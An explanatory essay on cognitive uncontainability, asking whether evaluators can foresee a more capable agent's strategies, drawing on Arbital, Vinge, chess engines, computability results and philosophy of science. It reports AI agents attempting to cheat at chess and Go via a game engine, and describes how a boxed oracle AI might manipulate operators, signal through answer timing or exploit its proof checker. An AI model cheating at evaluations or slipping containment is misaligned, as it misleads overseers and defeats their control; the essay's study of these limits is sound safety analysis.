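# Can evaluators list a superhuman agent's strategies in advance? Cognitive uncontainability and its evidence

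## What the claim says and where it came from

Cognitive uncontainability is an AI safety term for when an evaluator cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind, and so cannot say precisely what the agent can and cannot do. In the usual example, a human novice playing one of the strongest chess programs can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but does know that it will not suddenly reach out and tip the board over. Both the definition and the example come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an article on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of very capable AI.

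The chess game illustrates the terms used here. An agent is anything that selects actions to reach a goal, whether a search algorithm, a game program or a person. In the example, it is the chess program. The evaluator is the person or group trying to say in advance what an agent could do, in this case the novice. A strategy is a course of action that reaches the goal, such as giving up a bishop to draw the enemy king into the open and then checkmating it; a single move is only a step. A domain is a setting with its own options and rules, and the example has two, the chessboard and the wider world around it. A regularity is a dependable fact about how a domain works that an agent can use, whether or not the evaluator knows it. For instance, a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, which many beginners don't know.

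Uncontainability depends on the domain and the evaluator. A novice may be baffled by a chess program's play but find the program easy to contain off the board, and a grandmaster could list far more of its plans than the novice could. The novice's confidence that the program will stay on the board also depends on what the program can access. An ordinary chess engine only outputs moves, but a present-day AI agent may also read files and run commands while playing, which makes that confidence less secure. In *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents played chess and Go from favourable positions against another model, with access to a configuration file that pointed to a game engine. Honest play meant not using the engine. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for Grok 4.7.

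In some small domains, extra intelligence gives no advantage. A person who has learned the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe already plays perfectly, so a flawless opponent can do no better than draw. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately far-fetched exception, in which the agent modulates some transistors to form a wireless radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Such an agent's options would have included the real world all along, which is a much more complicated domain than tic-tac-toe. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* distinguishes the formal game from "tic-tac-toe against a human player", whom an agent might bribe or distract. It predicts uncontainability in rich domains, which are roughly those that are too large to search through and have no easy limit on what an agent can achieve.

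An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than its evaluator. It might be less capable overall but still search a part of the domain that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

### The strong form

Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a harder case, in which the agent knows facts that the evaluator doesn't and can use them to form strategies that the evaluator would not recognise in advance as successful. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might well understand the idea of running river water over nearby surfaces, but if shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would see no reason to think it a good solution.

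*Strong uncontainability*, a companion article, moves the example back to the tenth century and describes what the householder doesn't know, including how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor motor. Even a householder who imagined the exact blueprint by luck wouldn't expect it to cool anything. The article therefore uses a narrower definition, in which a strongly uncontainable agent has strategies that rely on causes and effects the evaluator cannot currently model. Even if told the exact strategy, the evaluator would not expect it to work well until someone supplied the background facts.

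The words "in advance" matter a lot here. If someone ran the air conditioner for ten minutes, the householder would see that it worked, and a patient teacher could probably explain why. The article leaves open whether a machine could have methods that no explanation would make clear to people, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

People in the two centuries had different knowledge but nearly the same brains. The example is therefore good evidence that missing facts can prevent recognition, but much weaker evidence about an agent that knows the same facts as its evaluator and thinks better.

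### Vinge's unwritten story

The worry predates the term and began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, was a high-school senior who wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His younger sister, he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, thought the plot sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off the important one, with the human hero. The editor John W. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story for *Analog*.

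Vinge never wrote the important story, but he once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. *Vinge's Law*, an article that reprints his account, also gives Yudkowsky's version of the lesson, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too.

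An author can cheat by picking only puzzles the character can solve, planting useful objects a few chapters early, or simply declaring that a clever-sounding plan works. An evaluator of a real agent can do none of this. Whether a real plan works depends on facts about the domain that the evaluator may not know.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extended the difficulty from a single character to the whole future. He wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where greater-than-human intelligence arrives. He also distinguished minds that are only faster from minds that are better in some deeper way, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever produce a human insight. Similarly, when evaluators list strategies, more time will turn up those they missed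 for lack of time, but it may not help if they lack the concept a strategy depends on.

By 2003 Vinge had told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after such a change is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. Yudkowsky's claim is much narrower. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which starts from Vinge's remark, explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

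### Four ways an evaluator can fail

Yudkowsky's definition has two halves, and the chess novice fits one of them better than the other. The novice plainly can't hold all the program's strategies in mind. But the novice can make at least one very sharp prediction about what the program can do, namely win. What stays blurry is anything finer, such as whether the program could still win after giving away its queen. It helps to pull apart four things an evaluator might be unable to do:

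- Predict the exact action. Which move will the program play next?
- List the strategies. In what ways might it win?
- Recognise a winning strategy when shown it. If someone laid out the winning plan beforehand, would the novice see that it wins?
- Bound the outcome. What is the most that the program could achieve, and how large a handicap could it overcome?

In its ordinary form, cognitive uncontainability mainly means that evaluators can't list an agent's strategies in advance. The strong form means they can't recognise them. Vingean unpredictability means that a predictor can't predict an agent's exact actions because the agent is more capable in that domain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* confines this unpredictability to domains too complicated for perfect play.

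An entry in a list of strategies is useful only if it gives some information about how the agent would succeed. "It will make legal moves" covers everything a chess program can do on the board, but it doesn't help the novice predict how the program will win. Arbital allows for such abstract entries by saying that an uncontainable agent's creativity goes outside "all but the most abstract boxes we imagine".

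A list can also omit a new instance of a known kind of strategy, or a whole kind. A novice who has listed forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, may still overlook a particular fork. If the novice has never heard of zugzwang, in which every available move worsens a player's position, the list will lack that whole class. Missing a class is more serious, since someone who has thought of forks can at least guard against forks in general.

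An evaluator can fail to predict the action and still have a complete list. Picture a taxi driver taking a passenger across a river that has three bridges. The driver knows the traffic and the passenger doesn't, so the passenger can't say which bridge the driver will choose. The passenger can still write down all three. (A ferry that the passenger had never heard of would spoil the list, but that is a fact about the river and has nothing to do with the driver's better judgement about traffic.)

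An evaluator whose list is incomplete may still understand the strategies missing from it, just as people understand most good ideas that others have first. Suppose the eleventh-century householder had thought only of shade and thick walls, and a neighbour then proposed running river water through the house. The householder would see at once why it might work.

An evaluator may also fail to recognize that a strategy will work, yet still know a limit on what it can achieve. *Strong uncontainability* observes that chemistry is well enough understood for us to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. To adapt this example, suppose an agent is given a tonne of lead ore containing ten grams of gold and asked to extract as much gold as it can by chemistry alone. A chemist who reads the agent's recipe may not see that it will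 work, perhaps because it relies on an unpublished reaction, but can still conclude that it will yield at most ten grams. That limit is only as reliable as the rule behind it, and it depends on the restriction to chemistry, because nuclear reactions can turn one element into another.

According to Arbital's summary, strong uncontainability "may" also mean that we cannot readily put a low upper limit on an agent's success. The gold ore example supports this caution.

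*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) does not keep these failures apart. It gives cognitive uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, which it defines as the inability to predict precisely and consistently what specific actions an intelligent system will take. Later, it says cognitive uncontainability means that people could not conceive of all the strategies such a system might use. The taxi passenger cannot predict the specific actions but can conceive of all the strategies. Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can predict a superhuman agent's exact actions, but that would not by itself show that nobody can list its strategies.

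The distinction matters in practice because people who judge whether an AI system is safe often start from a list of harmful things it might do, then argue that it can't or won't do each of them. Such a judgement can miss any harm that isn't on the list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), treats identifying hazards as the foundation of safety assurance, but finds it currently unclear which hazardous events evaluators should identify in frontier AI systems (the most capable ones). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI companies' risk policies, includes a criterion for open-ended searches for unknown risks. One policy scored 0% on this criterion because it had no procedure for the company or outsiders to run such a search before release. Tests have a similar limitation.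 Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench is evidence only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted, not that it doesn't cheat.

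## Why a stronger player's moves are hard to predict and its victory is not

The usual argument that people can't predict a more capable agent's exact actions uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital gives it in a couple of sentences, which come apart into four steps:

1. Suppose someone could name the exact move that Deep Blue would make in any position.
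2. That person could sit down at a board, ask at every turn what Deep Blue would play there, and play it.
3. They would then be as strong as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone weaker than Deep Blue must fail to predict at least some of its moves.

This applies to the people who built the program. Once it played better chess than they did, they could no longer work out its moves in their heads. They still knew how it chose its moves and that it would try to win.

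Yampolskiy's proof has the same form, with a superintelligence in place of Deep Blue. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

In the Deep Blue argument, the last step rests on the results of chess games. Yampolskiy derives it from a definition, which makes the proof more general but also makes it depend heavily on the step from "can make the same decisions" to "is as smart". Someone who got the decisions by running a copy of the system would not become smarter. Yampolskiy also claims only that nobody can predict such a system "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

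### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still assign a probability to each possible move. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game. A forecaster who knows nothing else can give each move a 5% chance. This forecast is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Over 100 such positions, the forecaster makes 2,000 forecasts of 5%, and exactly 100 come true, one per position.

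Arbital then describes a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the forecaster's own probabilities for Deep Blue. The forecaster therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move. But Deep Blue will win, while RandomBlue will soon start giving its pieces away.

The same puzzle arises with a better forecaster, one who knows some chess. Suppose this forecaster is still well calibrated and, on each turn, assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that look terrible. In a 40-move game, Deep Blue and RandomBlue will each make about two of these moves on average, and RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one. RandomBlue's are usually as bad as they look, while Deep Blue's usually have a reason that the forecaster missed.

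Someone with limited computing power can give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probability of playing each move and still expect different results. With unlimited computing power, the same beliefs about every move would lead to the same belief about the result, because the result of a chess game follows entirely from its moves. For example, suppose a position has just two legal moves, A and B, where one wins by force and the other loses. A weak player is 90% sure that A wins. They trust Deep Blue to find the winning move, so they give it a 90% chance of playing A. RandomBlue therefore also plays A 90% of the time. But the weak player is certain that Deep Blue will win, and gives RandomBlue only an 82% chance (0.9 × 0.9 for playing A when A wins, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for playing B when B wins).

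The weak player doesn't know which move wins. Deep Blue's choice depends on which move wins and RandomBlue's doesn't, so the weak player can assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves and still expect different results. If the weak player could calculate everything, they would put 100% on the winning move, RandomBlue would play it every time, and the difference in expected results would disappear.

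Suppose the player chooses B. If the player is RandomBlue, the weak player's estimate of RandomBlue's chance of winning drops from 82% to 10%. If the player is Deep Blue, the estimate stays at 100%, and the weak player learns that B was the winning move.

Real positions have more moves and less certainty, but much the same reasoning applies. Deep Blue plays a move only if it calculates a higher value for that move than for every other legal move. If the forecaster expected move x and Deep Blue played z, then x may have been worse than the forecaster thought. But z had to beat all the other moves too, so it was probably better than the forecaster thought. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, its opponent therefore has reason to expect a worse game than before. This inference works only if the player is strong. A beginner's surprising moves are mostly blunders, and if a supposedly strong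 program keeps making odd moves and losing, we should conclude that it isn't strong.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in 2025 with a newer chess program, Stockfish 17. They did so in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that we would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. Everyone knows the rules of chess, but a footnote explains that those rules determine a vast structure of possible games, and no mind can see all of it. A stronger player knows more truths about that structure, so its surprising moves give a weaker player new information about it.

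They then extend the point to AI systems that act in the real world. As such a system gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

Even in chess, the claim that the stronger player will win needs some care. People are confident that Stockfish will win because it has an enormous record of winning, and a new kind of agent has no such record. Good moves also don't always produce a win. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to rate chess moves without searching ahead, and the largest reached grandmaster level against people in fast online games. But when a network was winning easily, several moves could all get the top rating, and it had no memory of its earlier plan. It could switch between different winning plans and end up drawing or even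 losing. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### What the copying argument leaves open

The argument implies that someone weaker than the agent cannot, without help, predict its every move exactly and in time to use the prediction. Several other kinds of prediction remain possible, and some are quite useful.

A predictor can be right about most of a stronger player's moves and still lose to it in nearly every game. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on Stockfish 16's move ratings, and one with nine million parameters picked Stockfish's top move in 63.0% of test positions. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Another network of the same size, trained on more games, had a tournament rating of 2025, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the training data had 2711.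 By the standard rating formula, a player that far behind scores about 2 points in 100 games. The first network also had about 1.6 billion of Stockfish's move ratings to learn from, and evaluators of a new AI agent won't have comparable data.

Being stronger than an agent doesn't make someone good at predicting it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often chess engines picked the same moves as human players. Strong versions of the neural-network engine Leela did better than any version of Stockfish, but they matched at most 46% of human moves. One of them matched 40%, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Yampolskiy suggests a simple heuristic that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. This heuristic must be incomplete if engines that would easily beat these players get more than half of their moves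 wrong. Predicting a weaker player requires predicting its mistakes, which is a different skill from playing well. The same researchers trained an engine called Maia on human games to predict human moves, and it matched more than 50% of them.

Predictors can also improve by studying the agent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tested each one on a weaker "student" network. The student had agreed with AlphaZero's first choice in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. After training on a small set of examples, it agreed more often in positions it hadn't seen. Four top grandmasters also did better after studying examples. Selection for this test had removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas, so the result shows that others can learn some of what a stronger player does, but not how much.

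A person with Deep Blue's code and unlimited time could predict its move by doing the program's calculations by hand, without understanding chess. That person would play as well as Deep Blue in a game without a clock, as the copying argument implies, but this method is no use to anyone who needs the prediction before the agent acts.

A computer can do the clerk's job much faster. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its move by running a second copy of the program with the same position, settings and thinking time. This doesn't contradict the copying argument, because a person with a copy of Deep Blue plays as well as Deep Blue. Evaluators can easily give a copy the same inputs in chess. But if an agent browses the internet or negotiates with people, nobody can supply all of its inputs beforehand, and the copy would have to act to get them itself.

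Finally, an evaluator may be able to rule out some actions without knowing which of the others the agent will take. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show when this is possible. They call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it believes will best achieve a known goal, and that it correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

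Even then, the observer may be unable to rule out any option. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each one works in its usual patients, 40% of whom have a particular blood pressure. It must now treat patients who also take a drug that gives them all that blood pressure. The old data don't show how the treatments would affect the other 60% once their blood pressure had changed. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the AI might believe that the second treatment is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Either belief would fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

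This AI is unpredictable because the observer can't see which model of the world it is using, and it doesn't have to be smarter than the observer for this to happen. The copying argument doesn't cover this kind of unpredictability, and making the observer smarter wouldn't remove it.

The medical example also shows that an evaluator can have a complete list of options without knowing which one the agent will choose. The same is true in chess, where the list is longer. Ruoss and colleagues needed only 1,968 labels to cover every possible move in the game, and a beginner with a rulebook can list the 30 or so that are legal in a given position. Shorter lists can also be useful. *Giraffe* (2015) describes a chess program of the same name. The program's neural network made a quick first guess that matched the best move found by a search 46% of the time, and its top three guesses included that move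 70% of the time. For quiet moves (roughly, those that capture nothing), the figures were 28% and 55%.

Nobody can predict Deep Blue's moves, but that doesn't show that nobody can list them. Arbital treats Vingean unpredictability as one of the core reasons to expect cognitive uncontainability. That inference needs a further step, which in chess comes from the length of plans. With 30 legal moves at each turn, the next three moves by each side can go about 729 million ways. The rules define all of these sequences, but nobody could read the full list, so a usable list has to group them into kinds of plan and may leave out a kind that nobody has thought of. Outside chess, there may not even be a rulebook from which to list the single moves.

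### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two general results about computation. Both are common in arguments that AI is unpredictable, but neither shows that any particular agent is unpredictable.

Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. One example is whether a program ever outputs the number 7. By the theorem, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. It may still be possible to settle the question for a particular program.

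Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, point out that engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves like one. Yampolskiy himself accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

A recent application to AI agents has the same limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers agents that can write and run programs. One such agent might run a program *p* and then, if *p* ever finishes, run a dangerous program *q*. Whether this agent is safe depends on whether *p* finishes. Deciding that is the halting problem, which no general method solves, so no method can sort all such agents into safe and unsafe.

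Despite their title, Franco and Gershenson accept that a single agent could in principle be proved safe. They show that every reliable method of certifying agents will miss some that are safe. They also show that deciding whether an agent is safe becomes solvable if its memory, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools all have fixed limits, provided that a checker can recognise a dangerous program. The checker can simulate the agent until it stops or starts repeating itself, but this would generally take far too long. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that works in every case. But this too is a worst-case result, and a given agent may be much easier to check.

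These results also have little to do with intelligence. The agent that runs *p* and then *q* follows a two-line script, and a smarter predictor would do no better, since the theorem applies to every possible procedure. Vingean unpredictability, by contrast, depends on who is predicting and goes away when the predictor is good enough. Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that agents get less predictable as they get smarter.

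Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do think the theorem matters for safety, because whoever wants to run a system bears the burden of proof, and an agent that can run arbitrary programs comes with no general guarantee. That is a good reason to ask for evidence about the particular agent. They also offer an argument that applies to particular agents. They suggest that an intelligent agent can't be certain how it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple procedure could predict its decisions with certainty, the agent could run that procedure on itself and know the answer early, so no such procedure exists. They admit that this doesn't rule out probabilistic prediction, since a person can be fairly sure, without giving it any thought, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Nor does it rule out a predictor more complex than the agent, though they doubt that anyone could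 build one that wasn't itself an intelligent system in need of prediction.

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what happens at the millionth step is to go through all the steps before it. To apply this idea to an agent, one would have to show that the agent's behaviour is irreducible in the respect that matters to the evaluator. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy himself cites, found that some irreducible cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, were still predictable on a large scale without keeping track of the small details. A game against Deep Blue is somewhat like this, because the loser can foresee the result without being able to predict the moves that lead to it.

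### When nobody knows the goal

We know a chess program's goal from the rules of chess. In their general version, Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that the agent will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. If nobody knows the destination, that prediction rules out almost no outcomes.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection against anyone who hopes to predict an AI system from its goals. If "the agent's goal" is just a summary of what the agent tends to do, then learning its goal already requires predicting its behaviour, and the argument is circular. If the agent picked up its goal in training, that goal may not be the one its trainers intended. They imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze. Outside the maze, with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had actually learned to prefer red floors. Writing a goal directly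 into the system would solve the problem, but they know of no way to build general AI like that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, was more hopeful. He suggested that people could narrow down a superintelligence's goals by asking what its creators are likely to value, but this could fail if the system, like the robot, learned a different goal from the one they intended.

The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as energy. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine. An engineer who found metal pipes in it could guess that the builders had wanted something rigid. Superconducting cables would suggest that they had wanted to move electrical power efficiently. The engineer could conclude that the builders were very intelligent without knowing what the machine was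 for.

This recovers some predictions, though fewer than a known goal would. "It will gather energy" is a testable prediction that helps an evaluator decide what to guard, but it leaves open how the agent will gather that energy. The engineer also has the easier job of working backwards from visible parts. Listing the parts before anyone had seen the machine would be much harder, and even working backwards requires knowing what the parts do. An engineer from 1850, decades before the discovery of superconductivity, could have studied those cables for a long time without working out their purpose.

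## How unknown regularities create strategies nobody listed

The engineer from 1850 lacked one fact, that some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. A missing fact can also keep people from seeing a strategy even when they know every object it involves. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), an economics paper on how beliefs change when people learn of new possibilities, gives an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever.

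The doctors knew about water, mosquitoes and yellow fever, but they did not know that mosquitoes carry the disease. Anyone who knew this and wanted to harm the French could have given every hospital a crate of bowls, which the doctors would probably have accepted gratefully.

### What makes a domain rich

On Arbital, a domain counts as rich for a given evaluator if the possible strategies are too numerous and too irregular for the evaluator to find all the best ones by searching. The domain's known rules must also give no easy way to show that some event can't happen or that some goal is out of reach.

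Tic-tac-toe fails the first condition because fewer than 6,000 positions can arise, and a computer can check them all. Irregularity matters as well as size. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from piles, and however large the piles are, a short calculation finds a winning move whenever there is one. The gold ore example from the first section meets the first condition but fails the second. Nobody could list every chemical recipe, but no recipe can extract more than the ten grams of gold in the ore. Chess has a few easy limits of this kind (a lone king can never give checkmate), but in most positions there are none to be found in the rules.

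Arbital's spectrum of domains runs from logical tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, through real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet, to the real world as a whole. "Logical" means the formal game, where legal moves are the only options. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go, even though Go is far more complex, because a player can bribe or distract a real opponent.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that nearly all real-world problems belong to rich domains, or might for all we know, because most real things affect many others. Its main example is a chess game played in the real world. Besides playing good moves, a player might choose moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, annoy the opponent or try to cause a memory lapse. The player might also offer candy, promise to lose later games, drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while the opponent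 looks away, bribe the referee, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. The list also includes a circuit that acts as a radio, which has a real precedent in evolved hardware, and ends with reaching the goal "via some entirely different path".

Most of these tricks are easy to think of, and tournament organisers already guard against several. A person wrote them all down, so they can't be examples of strategies that people fail to list, but they show how much larger the domain becomes once the players have bodies and money. The last entry is a placeholder for whatever the writer hadn't thought of.

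An agent also needs regularities that it can use, and the fact that most things affect each other doesn't guarantee these. A draft note on the same page gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls very slightly on the Moon. It seems that no agent could isolate any effect of that pull and control it. The chess list doesn't show how many usable regularities a typical domain contains.

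### The provability oracle and the one-third figure

Because "almost all" is vague, Arbital restates the claim as a probability. For any superintelligence with options more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle", we should assign at least a 1/3 chance that it is cognitively uncontainable.

Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a short set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. The oracle is an imaginary AI that only looks for proofs from those axioms. People choose a statement, the AI writes a proof, and a simple program checks it. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then destroys the proof, so people see only that digit.

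Each restriction blocks something the AI might do. People can't read its writing, because it might use the writing to manipulate them. Its one digit doesn't answer questions like "Which of these two policies is better?", because it could steer events by choosing the worse one. The operators control when its answers come out, because it might send a message through their timing. The AI runs in a shielded box, and it doesn't know the checking program's code, which makes the program harder to fool. An output of 1 then shows that the statement has a proof, while 0 shows only that the AI didn't supply a valid one.

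This setup is about as closed as theorem proving can get, but it still depends on the checking program having no flaw the AI could exploit. The oracle would also be much less useful than an AI whose proofs people could read.

The figure of 1/3 is not based on a calculation. It is a minimum, so someone could accept it and still think that a particular superintelligence is probably containable, although a one-in-three chance that it isn't would worry anyone deciding whether to switch it on. The restatement also covers only superintelligences, so it implies nothing about a less capable agent in a rich domain, which is what evaluators have mostly faced so far.

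### Counting combinations

A few missing facts could leave a large gap in an evaluator's list of strategies. Suppose a domain has 20 usable regularities, the evaluator knows 15 of them, and every strategy combines exactly three. There are 1,140 ways to choose three regularities from 20, and 455 ways to choose three from the 15 the evaluator knows. The evaluator can't build the other 685 combinations, about 60% of the total, because each includes at least one unknown regularity.

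Of those 685 combinations, 525 contain two familiar regularities and only one unknown. The share of strategies that include an unknown regularity grows as strategies combine more regularities. It would be 45% if each strategy combined two, and 81% if each combined five. When the evaluator discovers a sixteenth regularity, they can list 105 more combinations, all of which use it.

Evaluators can also miss strategies that use only facts they know. They could easily check the 455 possible combinations of three from 15 known regularities, but with 1,000 regularities there would be about 166 million. Chess players can miss strategies for the same reason, even though they know all the rules.

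The calculation leaves out at least three things. The first is how many combinations work, since most sets of three facts are useless. Suppose that 40 of the 1,140 work. The evaluator could in principle list all 40 if they use only known regularities, and none if they all need an unknown one, but the figure is 60% in both cases. Second, people may tend to discover the most useful regularities first, which would make the known combinations unusually productive. Third, though, people guard against the dangers they know about, so a strategy that still works against a well-defended target is more likely to use something the defenders don't know.

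It also matters whether the agent can find the combinations. An agent that knew the same 15 regularities as the evaluator would have the same 455 combinations of three. If it knew two more, it would have 680, about a third of which the evaluator could not list. Learning those two might require experiments, which take time and which people might notice.

The evaluator also doesn't know that there are 20 regularities. Someone who knows 15 will see the same 15 whether the domain contains 16 or 45, but the share of combinations that include an unknown regularity is 19% in the smaller domain and 97% in the larger one. *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives* (Sterpetti and Bertolaso, 2018) describes the same difficulty in science. Researchers can't explore all the alternatives to a hypothesis because they don't know the shape of the space that contains them.

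### Theories that nobody had conceived

That difficulty has a longer history in the philosophy of science. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which is safe only if the true theory is among those they considered. Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that this assumption is often unjustified, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the theory they accepted, and that later scientists adopted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and infers that today's fundamental theories probably have such rivals too. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis* (2009), Stanford describes the problem as the most significant challenge to scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true.

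Nineteenth-century optics provides a good example, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon recounts for a different purpose in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. In his account, physicists were comparing particle and wave theories of light. In 1831 David Brewster objected that the wave theory could not explain why certain gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight, but he couldn't explain it with particles either. The missing bands turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, which classical physics could not account for. A physicist who accepted one theory because the other had failed would still have had no explanation for the missing bands.

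Stanford's argument, if right, is evidence that able and motivated experts leave serious options off their lists without noticing. That supports cognitive uncontainability, but people can sometimes find a strategy without knowing the correct theory behind it. Engineers, for example, built good steam engines when many physicists thought heat was a fluid.

For evaluators, the main reply is that it matters how hard people have looked. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on social and historical facts, including how the scientific community is organised and how old the theory is. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a rival exists. If a search that would find an existing rival 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the search would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls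 only to 47%.

A lock that thieves have failed to open for decades is probably safer than a new one, but those thieves were human. If an agent can search where people search badly, people's failure to find a strategy is weaker evidence that the agent will also fail.

In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), Samuel Ruhmkorff denies that history gives us evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular domain of science. He still thinks that realists need evidence that there probably aren't any, and that science may provide it in the long run. Similarly, other people's incomplete lists don't prove that an evaluator's list of strategies is incomplete, but anyone who relies on that list needs some reason to think it is complete.

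### The catch-all hypothesis

Adding an entry for everything else makes any list complete. Salmon credits the name "catchall hypothesis" to the philosopher Abner Shimony. *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces an exchange in which the statistician George Barnard questioned whether anyone could list every hypothesis. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, agreed that people often can't, but said they can always add a catch-all "something else".

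*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of containing salmonella if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. This result is 3.2 million times as likely from a careless kitchen as from a careful one, so if those are the only possibilities, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she had originally given contamination a 1% chance and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, its probability after the five positive tests would be 98% by Bayes's theorem.

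The inspector couldn't have done this calculation for "something else" instead of contaminated strips. She would have needed to know how likely five positive tests were if something else was true, and that catch-all means only "none of the above". Salmon considers this likelihood completely intractable, because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

Salmon's solution is to compare the listed hypotheses only with each other. The catch-all then cancels out, and "careless" still beats "careful" by a factor of 3.2 million after the inspector begins to doubt her strips. This helps a scientist choose between two theories. An evaluator could use it to rank an agent's known plans, but not to calculate the agent's total chance of success, which includes the plans nobody listed.

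Salmon reads Shimony as wanting the catch-all to start with a fairly high probability, because the successful theory has so often been one that nobody had conceived when scientists were choosing. But Wenmackers and Romeijn cite a passage where Shimony suggests giving it no number at all. An evaluator who follows that suggestion avoids false precision but cannot calculate an overall risk, which requires a number the evaluator has little basis for choosing.

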